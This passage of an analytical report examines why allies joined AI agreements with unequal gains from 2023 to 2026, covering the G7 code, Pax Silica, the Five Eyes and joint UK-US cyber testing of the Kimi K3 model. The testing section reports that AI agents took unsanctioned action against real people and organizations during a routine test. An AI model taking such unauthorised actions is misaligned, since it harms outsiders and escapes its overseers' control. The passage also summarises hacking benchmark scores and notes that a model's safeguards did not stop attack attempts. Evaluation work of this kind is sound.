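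## Where allies cooperated although gains were unequal, 2023 to 2026

During the same years, allies signed several AI agreements from which American companies stood to gain most. Few governments stayed out, although more would be expected to if states turn down deals that favor a partner. The main cases, none of them legally binding, are the G7's code for AI developers, joint testing by government institutes, the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica and a statement by the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

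### The Hiroshima code and the Evian summit

Japan started the Hiroshima process when it hosted the G7 in May 2023. That October the leaders endorsed 11 principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Developers that follow the code test their models before and after release, publish the models' limits, share information about incidents and protect model weights from theft. Since 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has published companies' own reports on how they follow the code. The first 20 included reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and from Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

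Taking part in the G7 code takes some of a company's staff time. The United States gave up nothing, because seven leading American developers had made similar promises to the White House three months before the code appeared. Those companies probably gained most from the code, because it helped to spread terms they had already accepted, but every other G7 member still endorsed it. The EU did not have to drop its own standard in return, and within six weeks of the code's release it had reached a deal on the AI Act, which is binding.

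The G7 found it much harder to reach agreement at the Evian summit of June 2026 than it had on what companies should do, because a deal at Evian would have required Washington to give up some control over American models. The leaders discussed the trusted-partner scheme but made no commitment on access to the models or on common rules.

### Testing Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year they examined new models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which gave British officials access to the models before most Americans had it.

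In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot opened to users on July 16 and planned to release as open weights by July 27. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before attackers could download and run the model themselves.

One of their two tests was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it for getting through the earlier stages of an attack, while GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%.

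The other test, "The Last Ones," simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Best American models | 28.5 |

The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is rather uncertain.

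The assessment treats AISI and CAISI as one team, so it is hard to tell which of them did what. It credits the charts to CAISI. The simulated network was probably Britain's contribution, since AISI had used it to test Mythos Preview in the spring. Britain also spends more on this work. AISI's 2025 budget was about £66 million, several times CAISI's.

Both governments learned that Chinese open-weight models were improving but still well behind American ones. The institutes published the results, so everyone else, including Moonshot, learned this too. The commercial benefit was less evenly shared, because an official finding that American models are far ahead is useful to the companies that sell them, and Britain has no comparable developer. Britain took part although it was paying more than the United States and had less to sell.

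The United States made a small concession. The testers switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove, so that they could measure the American models' maximum capabilities. Any British staff who worked on those tests saw the models' full hacking ability. But they did not need the weights to see it, and a developer can refuse to submit its next model. The work also carries risks for AISI, which has disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber tests.

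### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains more secure, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the first seven signatories as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology and to cooperate on protecting it, but set no quotas, deadlines or penalties.

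Even the wording of Pax Silica seems to have been flexible. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* calls for networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern" and praises President Trump's call for American leadership. Australia's version leaves out both. A government that trades heavily with China would find the Australian text easier to defend.

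Membership grew quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. They include Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Greece, Norway and the EU itself, as well as India, the Emirates, Qatar and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). France and Canada are not on that list.

At a summit in Washington on June 25, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Estonia signed, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), although it remains bound by the EU's AI Act. Because Estonia could sign without changing its laws, it gave up little by doing so.

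On November 15 the United States and nine partners went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) presents as an effort to stop the unauthorized transfer of technology. According to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the signatories set up five working groups but did not adopt a common list of controlled goods or a binding limit on exports to China. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that some EU members thought the terms broad enough to interfere with European technology policy.

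### How Pax Silica divides the benefits

Pax Silica has no formula for sharing gains, and it has produced few so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any of the money had been spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo in Panama and speed up shipments from trusted companies.

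In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results. The investors he mentions are Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, so partners may supply much of the money.

Bean describes the design as hub-and-spoke, with the United States making a separate agreement with each partner. This favors the United States, which can gain from every agreement while each partner gains only from its own. But it gives no single partner much reason to refuse. If each of 24 partners makes a deal worth 1 to itself and 1 to the United States, the United States gains 24 and each partner gains 1, a gap of 23. A partner that refuses gets 0 while the United States still gets 23 from the others, so the gap is the same. Joining therefore leaves the partner 1 better off, however large its k is.

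If each deal is worth 2 to the United States, joining widens the gap by only 1, from 46 to 47, so a partner would refuse only if its k were above 1. The large total gap does not matter, because no partner can change most of it.

### Why the EU joined in the middle of a quarrel

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration while the US government was still barring Europeans from Anthropic's newest models, although the dates make this less surprising.

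- **March 27:** EU governments fail to approve talks with Washington. France would have voted against, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, though Paris disputes that it alone caused the delay.
- **June 3:** Their ambassadors authorize the Commission to join, without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026)).
- **June 12:** Commerce Secretary Lutnick sends his letter to Anthropic.
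- **June 23:** A senior Commission official travels to the United States to sign (Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026)).

So EU governments made up their minds before the ban. They could still have postponed the signing as a protest, but did not.

France had been the strongest critic. It described the initiative as an attempt to colonize Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France was objecting to dependence, and the Commission responded by obtaining assurances. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that Washington confirmed Pax Silica would not replace the G7's work, and that the Commission told governments the EU would keep its freedom to regulate. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions, but nobody seems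 to have asked that the United States gain less.

Some governments also feared that Washington would try to divide the EU by dealing with its members one at a time. Joining together reduced that risk. If the EU had stayed out, each country would have had to decide alone whether to follow Germany and the Netherlands. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives more secure supplies and new opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing. The Commission even presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, three weeks after it proposed reducing dependence on American technology.

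At the June summit, The National asked about the ban on Anthropic's models, and a State Department representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive." A government that mainly feared falling behind the United States would have disliked hearing this from the organizers, but there is no sign that anyone withdrew.

The United States gave up no identifiable advantage. Members spent little, though they annoyed China, whose foreign ministry criticized closed and exclusive groups on AI.

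### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. On June 22, 2026, ten days after Lutnick's letter, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was changing cyber risk rapidly and that they had to "act swiftly to remain ahead." At the time, nobody could use the two models the letter covered.

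The countries' interior and security ministers addressed access when they met in Sydney on August 25 and 26. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026) commits them to work with industry on several priorities, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity. It does not define "timely" or specify which organizations would get access. The ministers report only that they "discussed" the more sensitive question of which characteristics mean a model needs extra government scrutiny. They also shared lessons from exercises in which officials rehearsed responding to an AI emergency.

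The promise of timely access goes beyond what the G7 achieved at Evian. If Washington carried it out, American organizations would lose part of their head start. But the Department of Homeland Security represents the United States at these meetings, while the Commerce Department decides on export restrictions. The statement does not limit the Commerce Department's powers, and it includes no request for money from the five governments.

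### Gains that cannot become power, or a common threat?

In Robert Powell's model, a partner's gain matters only if the partner can turn it into power, which offers one reason why these agreements went ahead. The table applies this condition and lists the threat that members share.

| | Could one member use the gains against another? | Shared threat |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Hardly | Accidents and misuse of AI |
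| Joint testing | To a small degree, through knowledge of what unreleased models can do | Attackers with AI, including Chinese open-weight models |
| Pax Silica | Possibly, through trade data and control over supplies | China's hold on minerals and parts |
| Five Eyes statement | Yes, if access follows | Hostile states, criminals and terrorists |

Powell's condition fits the Hiroshima code well, and it helps explain why the G7 could not agree on access to Mythos 5, which can find flaws in an ally's networks as easily as in an enemy's. It fits the other cases less well. The Panama system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and help decide whose goods move faster, so whoever controlled it could watch its partners' trade and perhaps slow some of it. The Five Eyes have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, although such information would be useful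 against an ally in a trade negotiation.

A common threat explains the Five Eyes better. Suppose a deal gives an ally 2 and the United States 8, and the ally's k is 0.5. The ally's utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so it refuses. Now suppose the deal also gives both countries protection from a shared danger, worth 3 to each. The ally gets 5 and the United States 11. The gap is still 6, but the ally's utility rises to 2, so it accepts. Protection from a shared danger can outweigh a gap without reducing it, because it adds the same amount to both payoffs. Such cooperation is compatible with realism because it does not require k to be zero.

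If the common threat from China holds Pax Silica together, the countries most exposed to Chinese pressure should have joined first. To some extent they did. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, punished South Korean companies in 2017 over a missile defense system and restricted Australian exports from 2020, and all three countries signed on the first day. France, which has faced less of this pressure, hesitated. But Kazakhstan, Qatar and Costa Rica joined without a comparable reason to fear China, while Canada, whose canola China hit with tariffs in 2025, is not a member. The common threat accounts for the founders, but later members seem to have joined because they decided they had little to lose.

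### Did the agreements ask too little?

A skeptic would say that allies cooperated despite unequal gains only because the Pax Silica declaration required little of them. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy. CEPA's *Pax Silica* finds the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague.

Low stakes alone do not fully explain why allies cooperated. In Grieco's formula, reducing both sides' gains in proportion makes the utility smaller but does not change its sign. At k = 2, a deal worth 1 to an ally and 2 to the United States has a utility of −1 for the ally, and a deal ten times as large has a utility of −10. If refusing had a utility of zero, the ally would refuse both.

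An ally that refuses Washington usually does lose some goodwill. If that loss is 3, the ally signs the small deal, because −1 is better than −3, but still refuses the large one. With this loss included, the skeptic's argument works, and it considerably weakens these cases as evidence against realism. A government could sign the Hiroshima code, the Pax Silica declaration and the Five Eyes statement while caring a great deal about relative gains, and show it only when a deal threatened a large relative loss.

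Joint testing is the hardest case for the skeptic to explain. Britain could have kept testing models alone without offending anyone, yet it has spent tens of millions of pounds a year on work whose results American companies and officials can use. The American side let foreign officials examine unreleased models, though it had no obligation to. Even so, Britain's spending is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier data center, and the United States shared the chance to test its models, which is much less than sharing the ability to build them.
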